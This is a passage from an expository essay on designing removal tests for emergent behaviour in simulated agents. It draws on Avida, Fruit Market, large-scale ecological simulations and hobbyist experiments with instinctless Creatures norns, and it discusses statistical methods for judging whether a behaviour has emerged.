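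The results in the middle row show why removing seeds one at a time can mislead. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of dropping one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. Its overall frequency fell from 46 to 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These results alone would suggest that none of the simpler rewards mattered much, but EQU never evolved when all eight were removed. The list should therefore include related ingredients as a group as well as separately.

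Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that could build on other useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply defends the experiment well as a test of evolutionary theory, but in a removal test the experimenter is looking for such favourable conditions in the setup.

The Avida experiment concerns evolution, not lifetime learning. The reward makes a program run faster and leave more copies, and EQU develops over many generations. Fruit Market is a parallel case with agents that do learn. An agent there that hadn't eaten for 30 steps lost one unit of reward per step until it ate. This hunger penalty has nothing to do with trade, and trained agents hardly ever incurred it, but virtually no trade emerged when Johanson and colleagues removed it.

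The researchers tested the explanation that hunger gives agents a reason to carry spare fruit. Without the hunger penalty, agents mostly harvested the fruit they preferred, though inefficiently, and ate it straight away, so they had nothing to exchange when they happened to make an offer. When the researchers also made it impossible for farmers to harvest the other kind of fruit, trade returned, though it took longer to appear. So trade doesn't always require the hunger penalty, but it did in the standard version of the world.

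### Evolution without a designer's reward

Removing the reward signal does not remove innate behaviour. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) describe simulations without a reward signal, run at Harvard's Kempner Institute with populations that reached 60,000 agents or more. The agents live on a grid and collect water, energy and biomass, the material they need for offspring. Those that collect enough can reproduce, and each child gets a mutated copy of its parent's neural network. In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study, as saying that an agent changes only through mutation. Whatever these agents do is therefore innate in the sense used here, even though nobody designed it.

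One set of runs used a map with sea and a beach. Early agents that wandered inland often couldn't find their way back to water and died, and their biomass piled up on land. Some populations then evolved to travel inland, collect this biomass and return to the water, which the researchers call mining. They counted a run as having a mining event if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They varied the size of the world and whether agents had a compass, and did four runs of up to two million steps for each combination.

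| World size (cells) | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In a further analysis of 192 runs, a compass raised the rate at which mining appeared by a factor of about 35, with a plausible range of 14 to 89. Enlarging the world from 128 × 128 to 512 × 512 raised the rate about sixfold.

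Bejjani and colleagues found that mining evolved more reliably in a few large worlds than in many small ones with the same total area. It evolved in all four large worlds and 15 of 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the 64 small ones. Walsman's explanation is that a larger population is less likely to die out early and has more time to recover from setbacks. Mining also evolved more reliably when there was more biomass at the start. The initial number of agents made little difference, because populations soon grew or shrank to what the food could support.

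The researchers tested vision on a different map, the Ocean. In the 512 × 512 version, agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them spent about 26 per cent of their time moving and 53 per cent eating, compared with 42 and 40 per cent for blind agents. Their populations averaged about 16,300, more than twice the average for blind agents. They also attacked a third as often but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38. Agents with a 3 × 3 view behaved much like blind ones.

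Bejjani and colleagues conclude that vision led to better foraging and more specialised predation. The evidence for foraging is stronger, because blind agents can have high kill rates too, possibly because they sometimes gather in dense clusters. In the 128 × 128 world, blind agents killed slightly more agents per attack than sighted ones did.

A world without rewards can still contain many seeds. The designers gave the agents an attack that kills everyone in a 3 × 3 square in front of them, and they made a dead agent's resources stay where it fell, so that an agent could gain by killing. When they halved the damage, attacks became rarer.

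The compass is a less obvious case because its usefulness depends on the map. The researchers suspect that it works well on an island because walking straight east or west always leads back to water. Around a lake, where there is no such easy rule, two of four populations with a compass died out. On the island, three of four populations without a compass also evolved mining, so the compass isn't necessary there. An experimenter who listed the compass under "body" and the coastline under "world" could easily miss that together they form a seed.

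### Where to draw the line

If a compass, a hunger penalty and the size of the world can all affect whether a behaviour appears, the list could include everything. *Permissive and instructive causality*, a paper about mental health, makes a useful distinction. An instructive cause determines the features of its effect, as the speed and angle of one billiard ball determine how the next one moves. A permissive cause only affects whether something can happen, as an open door lets people through without determining who they are.

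In a removal test, the experimenter can identify seeds by comparing the behaviour with a rival that the agent could have learned instead, such as rolling a ball rather than hitting it. An ingredient that helps hitting more than rolling is a seed and should be removed. If it helps both equally, it is a general condition and can stay, as long as the experimenter reports it. The rule for changing weights can stay, and so can a bonus that treats all untried actions alike, but a rule that turns curiosity about a ball into a strike must be removed. This distinction is reasonable because the test is supposed to explain why the agent does one thing rather than another.

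Some philosophers of biology would call any such line arbitrary. They hold that there is no principled distinction between genetic causes and other causes of development. This view is known as causal parity, and *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* traces it to Developmental Systems Theory, which challenges traditional divisions such as nature and nurture. Similarly, in a simulation, ball play would disappear if the strike action, the reward, the learning rule or the ball were removed. Calling some of these "seeds" and others "conditions" may reflect only the experimenter's interests.

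The experiments on rewards give this objection some force. In Avida, the simpler rewards favoured EQU over fast copying, since populations with a reward only for EQU tended to have shorter genomes and quicker generations, but they probably didn't favour it over another complex function that used the same parts. Even an ingredient as general as the learning algorithm may be decisive. When Johanson and colleagues used an older algorithm in Fruit Market, no trade emerged, and half of the sixteen agents never did better than standing still.

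According to *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, critics of causal parity reply that causes can differ objectively, for instance in how strongly they contribute and how stable that contribution remains when circumstances change. The critics seem to have the better argument here, although nothing in a simulation determines which rival to compare the behaviour with. Once the experimenter has chosen a rival, it is a matter of fact whether an ingredient favours the behaviour over it, and running the simulation with and without the ingredient can settle the question.

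The line becomes arbitrary if the experimenter picks the rival after seeing the result. The experimenter can avoid this by writing down the behaviour, the rival and the sorted list beforehand, and by treating doubtful ingredients as seeds. If the behaviour disappears because an ingredient was wrongly removed, the experimenter can put it back and rerun the test, whereas a seed left in by mistake may go unnoticed.

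## Removing the seeds and raising the agent again

After sorting the list of seeds, the experimenter removes them. The several removal methods each produce a slightly different agent. The timing of removal also matters, because a seed may have its whole effect early in the agent's life.

### Ways of taking a part out

Suppose a creature's brain has a connection of weight 0.3 from boredom to striking. Boredom runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the connection adds an average of 0.15 to the strike unit's activity. The sight of a toy adds another 0.4, and the creature strikes whenever the total exceeds 0.5. At average boredom, the total with a toy in sight is 0.55, so the creature strikes.

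Deleting the connection removes both the push towards striking and a route through which the creature could have learned to strike when bored. If ball play then fails to appear, either loss could be responsible. Deletion can also damage unrelated parts. In a genome that lists 300 weights in order, deleting the tenth number moves every later weight up one place, onto the wrong connection. The original *Creatures* avoids this problem because, as Grand and colleagues explain, markers in the genome separate each gene from the next.

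Silencing leaves the part in place but makes the program skip it. This is easy to reverse, which helps the experimenter compare the same agent with and without the seed. But offspring still inherit a silenced gene, and a mutation could switch it back on if the program lets that setting mutate.

Setting the weight to zero removes the connection's initial influence but lets learning strengthen it later. This is usually the best choice for a connection that can learn, but zero isn't always neutral. In the example, the total at the sight of a toy drops to 0.4, so the creature never strikes a toy, however bored it is. Setting the drive itself to zero would be worse, because a creature that is never bored can't learn what relieves boredom.

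Randomising the weight erases its original value but keeps its typical size. If random weights are positive as often as negative, about half of the newborns will still have a link that favours striking when bored, as the old one did. With enough newborns, the experimenter can check whether those with a higher weight took up ball play more often.

The last option is to replace the part with a neutral one, such as a constant input of 0.15. The strike unit then keeps its usual level of activity, but boredom no longer affects it. The constant still gives striking an advantage over rolling the ball, unless rolling gets the same amount. Wu and colleagues avoided this by giving all three of a newborn's actions the average of their values, so that none had an advantage.

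Running the test with two of these methods takes little extra work in a simulation. For example, if the creatures still play with the ball after the connection is zeroed but not after it is deleted, they probably needed it as a route for learning rather than as an initial push toward play.

### Before birth or in the adult

Removing a seed before birth tests whether the behaviour can develop without it, while removing the same part from an adult tests whether the developed behaviour still depends on it. The results can differ because an instinct may start a habit that later continues without it.

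Imagine a creature that strikes a ball if striking is worth more to it than walking past, which is worth 0.3. An instinct adds 0.5 to the value of striking from birth. The learned part of the value starts at zero, and each hit earns a reward of 0.8. If the creature closes a fifth of the remaining gap after each hit, as in the harvesting example, then after n hits:

learned value = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^n)

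This gives 0.16 after one hit, 0.288 after two and about 0.39 after three. Removing the instinct after the third hit has no visible effect, because the learned value alone now exceeds 0.3. But a creature born without the instinct never strikes the ball, so it never learns to. Someone who tested only adults would wrongly conclude that the instinct had nothing to do with ball play.

Most agents also do some things at random, so a habit that would otherwise never form may form later. Suppose the creature makes one choice in twenty at random, from five possible actions. It then strikes about once in every hundred choices, and needs 300 choices on average to collect the three hits that make the habit self-sustaining. In a life of 200 choices, only about 32 per cent of creatures would get that far, though the rest could have learned ball play if they had lived longer.

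The mismatch can also go the other way. A creature that grew up with a boredom link may depend on it as an adult, so cutting the link stops its play. A creature raised without the link might still play because it strengthened a different connection instead.

A removal test is meant to show how a behaviour arises, so the experimenter must remove the seeds before they can act. In *Creatures 3*, a later game in the series, even removing them at hatching is too late.

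### How an instinct gets into a norn's brain

The brain of a *Creatures 3* norn has 15 regions, called lobes. One holds the strength of 20 drives, and others register what the creature sees, smells and hears. These signals meet in the combination lobe, which has 440 units. According to the Creatures Wiki, a fan-written reference site, each unit combines up to three inputs and responds only when all of them are present, for example when the creature is hungry and sees food. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* gives a slightly different account, in which each unit stands for an action paired with an object. The combination lobe feeds the decision lobe, where the most active of 13 units sets the next action. Learning changes how strongly a situation favours an action.

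The chemistry supplies the reward, as it did for eating in the first game. Grand and colleagues write the rule as two reactions, and players' accounts suggest that *Creatures 3* follows the same principle:

drive raiser + nothing else → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

An event that raises a drive therefore also releases punishment, which discourages whatever the creature has just done.

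A stimulus gene sets how an event actually changes a creature's drives. An instinct gene specifies a situation, an action and the change in a drive that the creature should expect. In *O brave new world, that has such creatures in it* (2020), a player prints examples of both from the genome of the grendel, an aggressive species that attacks norns. One instinct pairs hitting a norn with a fall of 1 in anger. The stimulus gene for hitting another creature lowers anger by only 0.065, so if the two numbers are on the same scale, the expected fall is about fifteen times the actual one. Another instinct pairs hitting a norn with a fall in fear, but the stimulus gene for hitting doesn't change fear.

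Norns acquire these expectations through dreams. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* explains that a sleeping norn experiences a situation and its consequence, with a new pair every five seconds, and that this strengthens the connections between the situation and the action. Norns also dream while they wait to hatch, so they hatch with connections already strengthened by events that never happened. An instinct therefore works more like practice than like a reflex.

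The timing of removal therefore matters. Silencing an instinct gene after hatching would prevent further rehearsal but leave the connections that dreams in the egg had already strengthened. A norn that never slept after hatching would keep the instincts it had rehearsed in the egg but miss those that switch on only in adulthood.

The player who printed the grendel genes wanted a gentler grendel, and replaced the instincts instead of silencing them. An angry grendel would now expect relief from hitting a toy, and a frightened one from pushing a toy. The edited grendel stayed calm near a norn, though it still hit the norn a few times. This was a sensible way to make a better pet, but it would fail as a removal test for two reasons. The replacement instincts added a new attraction to toys. The player also changed eleven genes besides those for colour, including one that had made the smell of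 norns produce anger, so nobody can tell which change calmed the grendel.

### The instinctless norns

A player known as Amaikokonut came much closer to a removal test in *Norns, sans Instincts* (2010), which describes norns with every instinct silenced. Ordinary norns hatch with instincts to eat when hungry, rest when sleepy, push toys when bored and use a lift when they feel too high or too low. In *Docking Station*, a companion game, they also have an instinct to push portals when crowded. Amaikokonut found it absurd that a norn might advise another to push a portal without ever having seen one.

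Amaikokonut opened a genome in the game's genetics editor and ticked a box labelled "Do not express (carry)" for every instinct gene. The genes stayed in the genome but had no effect, either in the egg or later.

| Behaviour | What the instinctless norns did |
|---|---|
| Eating | They could learn it, but young norns left alone usually died first |
| Breeding | Untaught norns hardly ever managed it |
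| Calling a lift | They didn't connect the call button with the lift's arrival |
| Getting food from a vendor | They didn't connect pushing the vendor with the food |
| Resting when sleepy | They didn't learn it, and generally rested only on command |

A norn could discover eating by happening to pick up food and put it in its mouth, but the habit formed only if this happened often enough. Breeding required norns to push each other, which few worked out. Amaikokonut ran a script that kept hatching new eggs, and recalled about one successful breeding in roughly eight hours. Norns that the player had taught the basics could usually look after themselves.

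These are a hobbyist's observations, and Amaikokonut didn't claim they were more than that. There was no comparison group of ordinary norns in the same world, and the breeding figure comes from memory. It is also unclear which genome the norns in the eight-hour run had. Amaikokonut pointed readers to a ready-made instinctless norn based on Creatures Full of Edits, a fan-edited genome that improves memory and learning, according to the Creatures Wiki. If the norns in the run had this genome, norns with the standard brain might have done worse.

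"Instinctless" may also be too strong a word, because stimulus genes can do more than change drives. In the grendel genome, the stimulus gene for being slapped also includes a suggested reaction, hitting back, with an intensity of 0.098. If norns' stimulus genes include similar suggestions, silencing the instinct genes would have left all of those suggestions in place as residual seeds.

### Why the norns didn't learn to rest

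The failure to rest is the best understood result, because Amaikokonut found a way to reverse it. A norn can choose to rest but not to sleep. Resting makes it less tired but more sleepy until it falls asleep, and its sleepiness drops only during sleep.

In the original game, as in the browser remake, a connection's sensitivity to reward fades after use. If it halved every two seconds, and sleep brought relief twenty seconds after the decision to rest, only about a thousandth would remain. (These times are invented, but any fading trace has this problem with a long enough delay.)

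In *Stop sleeping!* (2011), Amaikokonut describes changing the stimulus gene for resting so that it first lowered sleepiness and then raised it again "silently", leaving the usual net increase. The norns then learned. The evidence for this is indirect (they began advising other sleepy creatures to rest), and Amaikokonut was also making other changes to the genome at the time. This is still the best support for an explanation in the case, because the edit targeted one suspected obstacle and the missing behaviour then appeared.

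The result also shows that norns could learn to rest when sleepy, and that they originally failed because their world gave them no usable feedback for it. The instinct had made up for this by having them rehearse a benefit that resting didn't directly have. Amaikokonut's edit replaced that built-in expectation with a built-in reward, so the norns still weren't learning to rest without a seed.

Removing the instincts also made upbringing matter more, because without the instinct to push toys, how norns relieved boredom depended on what was around them. Amaikokonut raised two norns together in a place with almost no toys. They started pushing each other to relieve boredom, and grew up to be sociable and very good at breeding. When a bored grendel came by, one of them advised it to push a norn.

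Amaikokonut left a world running overnight with one trained pair of instinctless norns. By morning the population had reached its limit and gone through ten generations. The norns had gathered on a platform without toys, near a food dispenser that they could use without understanding vendors. Amaikokonut had also edited their genes so that pushing another norn relieved boredom nearly as well as playing with a toy, and suspected that they had started pushing each other to relieve boredom and bred as a result.

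That is very different from one breeding in eight hours, although the instincts were inactive both times. The founders' training, the food, the lack of toys and the edited rewards all differed, so we can't tell which mattered most. The later generations had no human teacher, but they grew up among adults who already knew what to do.

### Competing explanations for failed navigation

In 2010 Amaikokonut thought that instinctless norns could at least learn to use lifts, even if they couldn't manage call buttons. *The case for Navigation Instincts* (2011) reports that in further testing the norns didn't seem to learn that going up satisfied their drive to go up, and that even well-trained adults couldn't get through a basic navigation test. Amaikokonut switched the navigation instincts back on. The norns could then find their way around, and seemed as flexible as before in everything else.

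Tarlia, a commenter on the post, blamed the need for two actions in a row. A norn has to push the call button and then push the lift. Tarlia argued that norns can learn only the direct results of an action, for example that eating relieves hunger. This would also explain the trouble with vendors. Many reinforcement-learning programs get around the problem by assigning value to situations that have led to reward. Standing next to a lift becomes valuable, so the button that brings the lift becomes worth pushing. A norn that learns only from changes in its drives does not assign value to these intermediate situations.

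The game's designers seem to have used instincts as a substitute. Amaikokonut says call buttons and vendors rely on a "half-strength instinct trick". This presumably means the instinct to push the button is weaker than the instinct to push the lift, so a norn pushes the button only when no lift is nearby.

Another commenter objected that Amaikokonut's norns had been using "elevines", replacement lifts without call buttons, and had still failed even though these need only one action. This is a good objection to the two-step explanation, at least as a complete account, but it doesn't address the trouble with ordinary lifts and vendors.

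A commenter also proposed that the norns met the problem too late. In the commenter's own experiments, the stimuli and brain lobes for navigation seemed to appear only in childhood, after the baby stage. Norns without instincts also had trouble learning to push other norns when friendly, and friendliness is another drive that appears after babyhood. Perhaps a norn must have a drive as a baby to learn how to respond to it. The commenter suggested switching the navigation parts on at birth, and Amaikokonut planned to try it.

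Combining that change with both kinds of lift would separate the explanations. All the norns would have their navigation instincts silenced.

| Navigation parts switch on | Type of lift | If two-step actions are the obstacle | If late onset is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In childhood | With call button | Fail | Fail |
| In childhood | Without call button | Learn | Fail |
| At birth | With call button | Fail | Learn |
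| At birth | Without call button | Learn | Learn |

Amaikokonut's norns correspond to the second row, and their failure supports late onset. If norns failed in all four groups, something else would have to be stopping them. A likely obstacle is delay, as with resting, if the drive to go up decreases only some time after the norn pushes the lift. The experimenter would also have to test each group after the same amount of time with the navigation parts active. Otherwise, norns that had them from birth might do better just because they had practised for longer.

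### Side effects of removal

Removing a part may affect more than the behaviour being tested. Silencing the norns' instincts was meant to stop them hatching with ready-made knowledge, but it also disabled the food vendors, because the designers had relied on an instinct to make them work. A commenter on *Stop sleeping!* pointed out that norns sleep partly to reinforce their instincts, so norns without instincts shouldn't need nearly as much sleep. In the browser game, removing curiosity to test ball play might leave creatures that never approach unfamiliar food.

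The experimenter can look for such damage by checking behaviours that the removal should not have affected. If the altered agents move normally and learn an unrelated task as fast as ordinary agents, a failure to play with balls is more informative. Restoring the seeds in small groups also helps. Amaikokonut did this informally by restoring only the navigation instincts, which suggested that the norns' other learning didn't depend on those instincts being switched off.

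Early death is harder to deal with, because if a norn starves as a baby, the experimenter can tell that it didn't learn to eat in time, but not whether it would have learned to play. In an experiment on ball play, the simplest solution is to leave the eating instinct in, as long as it doesn't favour hitting balls. That isn't possible when eating is the behaviour being tested.

Another option is to help the creature survive, but that help can easily teach it the behaviour being tested. Amaikokonut's norns learned the basics from the player's on-screen hand, which can give commands as well as rewards. In a *Creatures 3* brain, the lobe that registers spoken verbs connects directly to the decision lobe, so telling a norn to eat makes it more likely to eat. The command replaces the instinct by causing the first few meals. If the norn keeps eating afterwards, this shows that it can maintain the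 habit, but not that it would have learned to eat without the command.

Even silent feeding can interfere. If a player gives a hungry norn nutrients in a way that lowers its hunger drive, the chemistry will release reward and strengthen whatever the norn was doing. A norn that was staring at a wall would become a little more likely to stare at walls when hungry. It would be safer to switch off death by starvation and let hunger rise and fall as usual. The norn then has as long as it needs to discover food, and only eating relieves its hunger. The experimenter should give ordinary norns the same protection, since a longer life gives them more time to learn too.

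## Measuring whether the behaviour has emerged

When both groups have lived equally long, the experimenter still needs a rule for deciding which creatures have taken up ball play, or they may count a stray kick as a success. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to choose one primary measure before the experiment and keep to it, even if another looks better afterwards.

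### What counts as ball play

Animal researchers have had to write such rules. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bees access to small wooden balls beside a clear path to food. To exclude most accidental bumps, they counted a roll only if the bee approached with its head and body in line with the ball, got on top and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds. They recorded 910 rolls, but individual bees made between 1 and 117, so the total is a poor guide to how many bees had the habit. Their criteria for play also required the animal to repeat the behaviour, which excludes one-off accidents.

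The researchers also measured the effect of context by sticking half of the balls to the floor. Before their first roll, the bees entered the fixed-ball and loose-ball areas about equally often (99 and 118 times in total). Afterwards, they entered the fixed-ball area 952 times and the loose-ball area 1,467 times. A similar score for simulated creatures would compare strikes at balls with strikes at plants, and strikes when bored with strikes when content. These should be rates per opportunity, because a creature that is bored most of the time will make most of its strikes while bored, even if boredom has no effect on striking.

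An agent that performs a behaviour once or twice has shown that it can do it, but not that it has made a habit of it. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) gave bees boxes of sugar solution that they could open by pushing a tab. They counted an opening when a bee pushed the tab at least half of the required distance, and called a bee a "learner" after two openings. In colonies with a trained demonstrator, 22 bees became learners and then opened a median of 27.9 boxes a day. In colonies without one, 14 bees met the same criterion but opened a median of 1.15 a day.

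The time limit also mattered. Without a demonstrator, only one bee became a learner in the two colonies tested for six days, and 13 did in the two tested for twelve. If the researchers had stopped every test after six days, they might have concluded that bees almost never discover the solution alone.

A longer limit also makes a negative result more convincing. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a harder box in which a bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push the other. No bee opened it in three untrained colonies, two tested for 12 days and one for 24. One bee completed the first step but neither continued nor repeated it. The researchers used two thresholds for this box, and called a learner "proficient" only if it opened at least ten boxes.

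A criterion for ball play might require a creature to hit a ball on at least three of its first ten days, and to hit it at least twice as often per opportunity when bored as when content. These numbers are arbitrary, but the experimenter can adjust them on a trial batch of creatures, then keep them fixed and leave that batch out of the results.

### The comparison groups

The developer of the ball-playing creatures reported a success rate without comparison groups. The table shows invented results for four groups of 50 creatures that a fuller test could include.

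| Group | Creatures that met the criterion | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds intact, learning on | 48 of 50 | Shows how much the seeds normally help |
| Seeds removed, learning on | 45 of 50 | The removal test itself |
| Seeds removed, learning off | 4 of 50 | Shows how often the behaviour appears without learning |
| Random actions | 7 of 50 | Shows how often chance alone meets the criterion |

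If the creatures with learning switched off had also scored 45, their behaviour would have to be built in, probably through a residual seed. If the random group had scored 45, the criterion would be too easy to meet. The two groups test different things, because a creature that can't learn may still have preferences, such as an attraction to new objects, while one that acts at random has none.

Every group needs the same worlds, time limit and scoring program. Krishnamachari recommends paired comparisons where possible. Here that would mean raising one creature from each group in the same world with the same random-number seed, so that an unusually easy world helps all four groups.

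### How much 50 creatures can show

The observed rate of 45 in 50 is 90 per cent, but another 50 creatures would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For a proportion, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of creatures, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval is 0.871 ± 0.085, so the true rate plausibly lies between about 79 and 96 per cent. The same formula gives about 3 to 19 per cent for the group with learning switched off. These ranges are far apart, so learning clearly matters in this invented example.

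The more familiar textbook interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It fails badly when p is near 0 or 1. If all 50 creatures succeed, it runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 93 to 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 data points, the textbook 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. Their paper is about tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for creatures.

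A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. If that rate is r, the probability of no successes in 50 attempts is (1 − r)^50, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.058. A result of 0 in 50 therefore gives a one-sided upper bound on r of about 6 per cent. The Avida populations that never evolved EQU when it was the only rewarded function could still have had a small chance of evolving it.

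Showing that removing the seeds made no difference is the hardest part. The group with seeds scored 96 per cent and the group without them scored 90 per cent. An interval for the difference, built from the two groups' Wilson intervals, runs from a drop of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 5. From 50 creatures per group, the experimenter can conclude that most creatures managed without the seeds, but not that the seeds were irrelevant.

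### Why colonies need separate treatment

Counting colonies instead of creatures makes discovery look much more impressive. Suppose each creature has a 10 per cent chance of stumbling on the act, independently of the others. The probability that a colony of 30 contains at least one discoverer is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

About 96 per cent of colonies would then "discover" ball play even if 90 per cent of creatures never played. Even if all ten colonies in a test succeeded, the share of creatures that play could still be only about 4 per cent. In the experiment with the simpler puzzle box, three of the four bee colonies without a demonstrator contained at least one learner, but most of these learners rarely opened a box.

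Creatures in the same colony are also not independent samples, because they share a supply of balls, may copy each other, and may all suffer from the same bad start. Two of the bee colonies each spent twelve days with the boxes and no demonstrator, but one opened 41 boxes and the other 269.

Pseudoreplication means treating related observations as independent. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated parents and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46 per cent, and only 22 per cent clearly counted the right unit. They set three conditions for a genuine replicate: the experimenter assigns each unit to a group independently, treats each one separately, and keeps the units from influencing one another. Creatures that share a world usually fail the last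 condition.

How much this matters depends on how alike the members of a group are. A standard formula for the effective sample size is:

number of creatures ÷ (1 + (colony size − 1) × correlation)

Luciano and Churchill (2025), in *The impact of co-housing on murine aging studies*, measured this correlation for the lifespans of more than 22,000 mice and found that it was about 0.05 within a cage. Allowing for shared cages usually made little practical difference to their results. With four mice to a cage, the formula divides the sample size by only 1.15. But at the same correlation, 300 creatures in ten colonies of 30 would count as about 122 independent creatures. If copying raised the correlation to 0.5, they would count as only about 19.

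The simplest solution is to raise each creature in its own world. If the experiment needs colonies, the experimenter can follow Krishnamachari's default and reduce each independent run to one number, such as the share of the colony that met the criterion. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten runs, and preferably 30. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used this approach for a simulated online forum, with 30 runs that had identical settings but different random-number seeds. The seeds have to differ because a deterministic simulation produces the same result every time it starts from the same state.

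### Time to discovery

Suppose creatures with seeds have a 15 per cent chance of discovering ball play in each hour of life, and creatures without seeds a 5 per cent chance.

| Hours of life | Discovered, seeds intact | Discovered, seeds removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

After 60 hours the groups look almost the same, even though the seeds tripled the hourly chance of discovery. The median time to discovery shows the difference: a little over 4 hours with seeds and about 13.5 hours without.

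The experimenter should record when each creature first meets the criterion. Creatures that never meet it must stay in the analysis as "longer than 60 hours". If the experimenter drops them and averages the rest, a group in which only a few creatures succeed, but early, can appear fastest.

### Agents that crossed a maze blind

Even a reliable success rate doesn't show how the agents succeed. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) evolved agents to get through mazes. Each agent had four sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Its neural network had a simple memory that carried information from one step to the next.

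The researchers wanted to check that the agents were using their sensors and hadn't just memorised a sequence of moves. They therefore evolved some agents with no input, and others whose only input was a counter that worked as a clock. The table gives the average number of generations before an agent reached the goal.

| Maze | With sensors | Counter only | No input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11.7 | 37.8 | 96.1 |
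| Hard | 153.3 | 597.4 | 1,154.7 |

The blind agents got through both mazes. The start and the walls never moved, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough. Herel and colleagues report that these agents failed completely when started from a slightly different point, but give no figures.

Someone who saw only the successful crossings could easily have thought the blind agents were finding their way. The sensors evidently made it easier for evolution to find a solution, but that doesn't show that any particular sighted agent steered by them. Moving the sighted agents' start as well would test this more directly. Similarly, a creature that always finds its ball in the same corner may have learned to swing in that corner, so the experimenter should move the ball before concluding that it has learned to play with balls.

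The time limit may also have affected this result. The researchers list a maximum of 1,200 generations, but the blind agents' times on the hard maze averaged 1,154.7 with a standard deviation of about 593. That is possible only if some runs continued well past 1,200. Under a strict limit, those runs would have counted as failures.

### An ablation with a threshold

Fedosov, Yakimenko and Stepanov (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence*, provide a useful model for reporting results. They built a simulated forager from simple units that fire faster when they detect no food. One unit alone makes the agent move in a circle. Further units take longer to respond and have crossed connections to the motors, so each one weakens the turn when it starts firing, and the circle widens into an outward spiral.

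The researchers called a behaviour emergent only if no single component produced it, it appeared reliably under the right conditions, and removing any of those conditions eliminated it. They scored the spiral from 0 to 1, with high scores when the agent moved steadily outwards while turning in a consistent direction. An average above 0.20 counted as a spiral. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Crossed wiring | Different response times | Average spiral score (95% interval) | Area visited (cells) |
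|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | – | – | 0.038 (0.032–0.044) | 38.3 |
| One unit | – | – | 0.067 (0.062–0.073) | 21.3 |
| Two units | Yes | Yes | 0.127 (0.118–0.137) | 49.4 |
| Two units | No | Yes | 0.060 (0.055–0.065) | 16.1 |
| Three units | Yes | No | 0.073 (0.067–0.079) | 120.0 |
| Three units | No | Yes | 0.088 (0.082–0.095) | 15.0 |
| Three units, complete circuit | Yes | Yes | 0.395 (0.377–0.413) | 82.6 |

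The last row is the positive control, a version in which the behaviour should appear. Without it, low scores in the other rows could mean that the measure couldn't detect spirals. The researchers also tested eleven versions they expected to fail. One moved in a perfect circle and scored 0.004, which is good evidence that the measure doesn't mistake circles for spirals.

The circuit never learns, so the experiment tests which parts of the design the spiral requires, not whether experience produced it.

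Which circuit scores highest depends on the measure. The three-unit version with identical response times visited more cells than the complete circuit, so it would have scored higher if the researchers had defined success as covering ground. The threshold applies to averages, not to single runs. The complete circuit's scores averaged 0.395 with a standard deviation of 0.292, so many runs probably fell below 0.20. The share of runs above the threshold would be a better measure for a claim that the spiral appears "reliably".

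Fedosov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that most of their conclusions held between 0.05 and 0.35. But they describe the positive control as the same circuit they used in another test, where it averaged only 0.165 in runs of 40 seconds instead of 60. If run length explains the difference, the same circuit passes the 0.20 threshold after 60 seconds but fails it after 40.

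## What survival or loss of the behaviour shows

Suppose an experimenter removes the listed seeds from 50 creatures, raises the creatures from birth and finds that 45 still play with the ball. If the measure is sound and the comparison groups turned out as expected, ball play has survived. The experimenter can conclude that these creatures didn't need the removed seeds to develop ball play in that world and within that lifespan. The seeds may still have an effect in ordinary creatures, and some seed may remain in the tested ones.

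### After survival

A seed can cause a behaviour in an agent that would have developed it anyway. For example, a link from boredom to striking might start an ordinary creature playing, while a creature without the link starts some hours later through random choices. The test correctly shows that play can develop without the link, even though the link started it in the ordinary creature.

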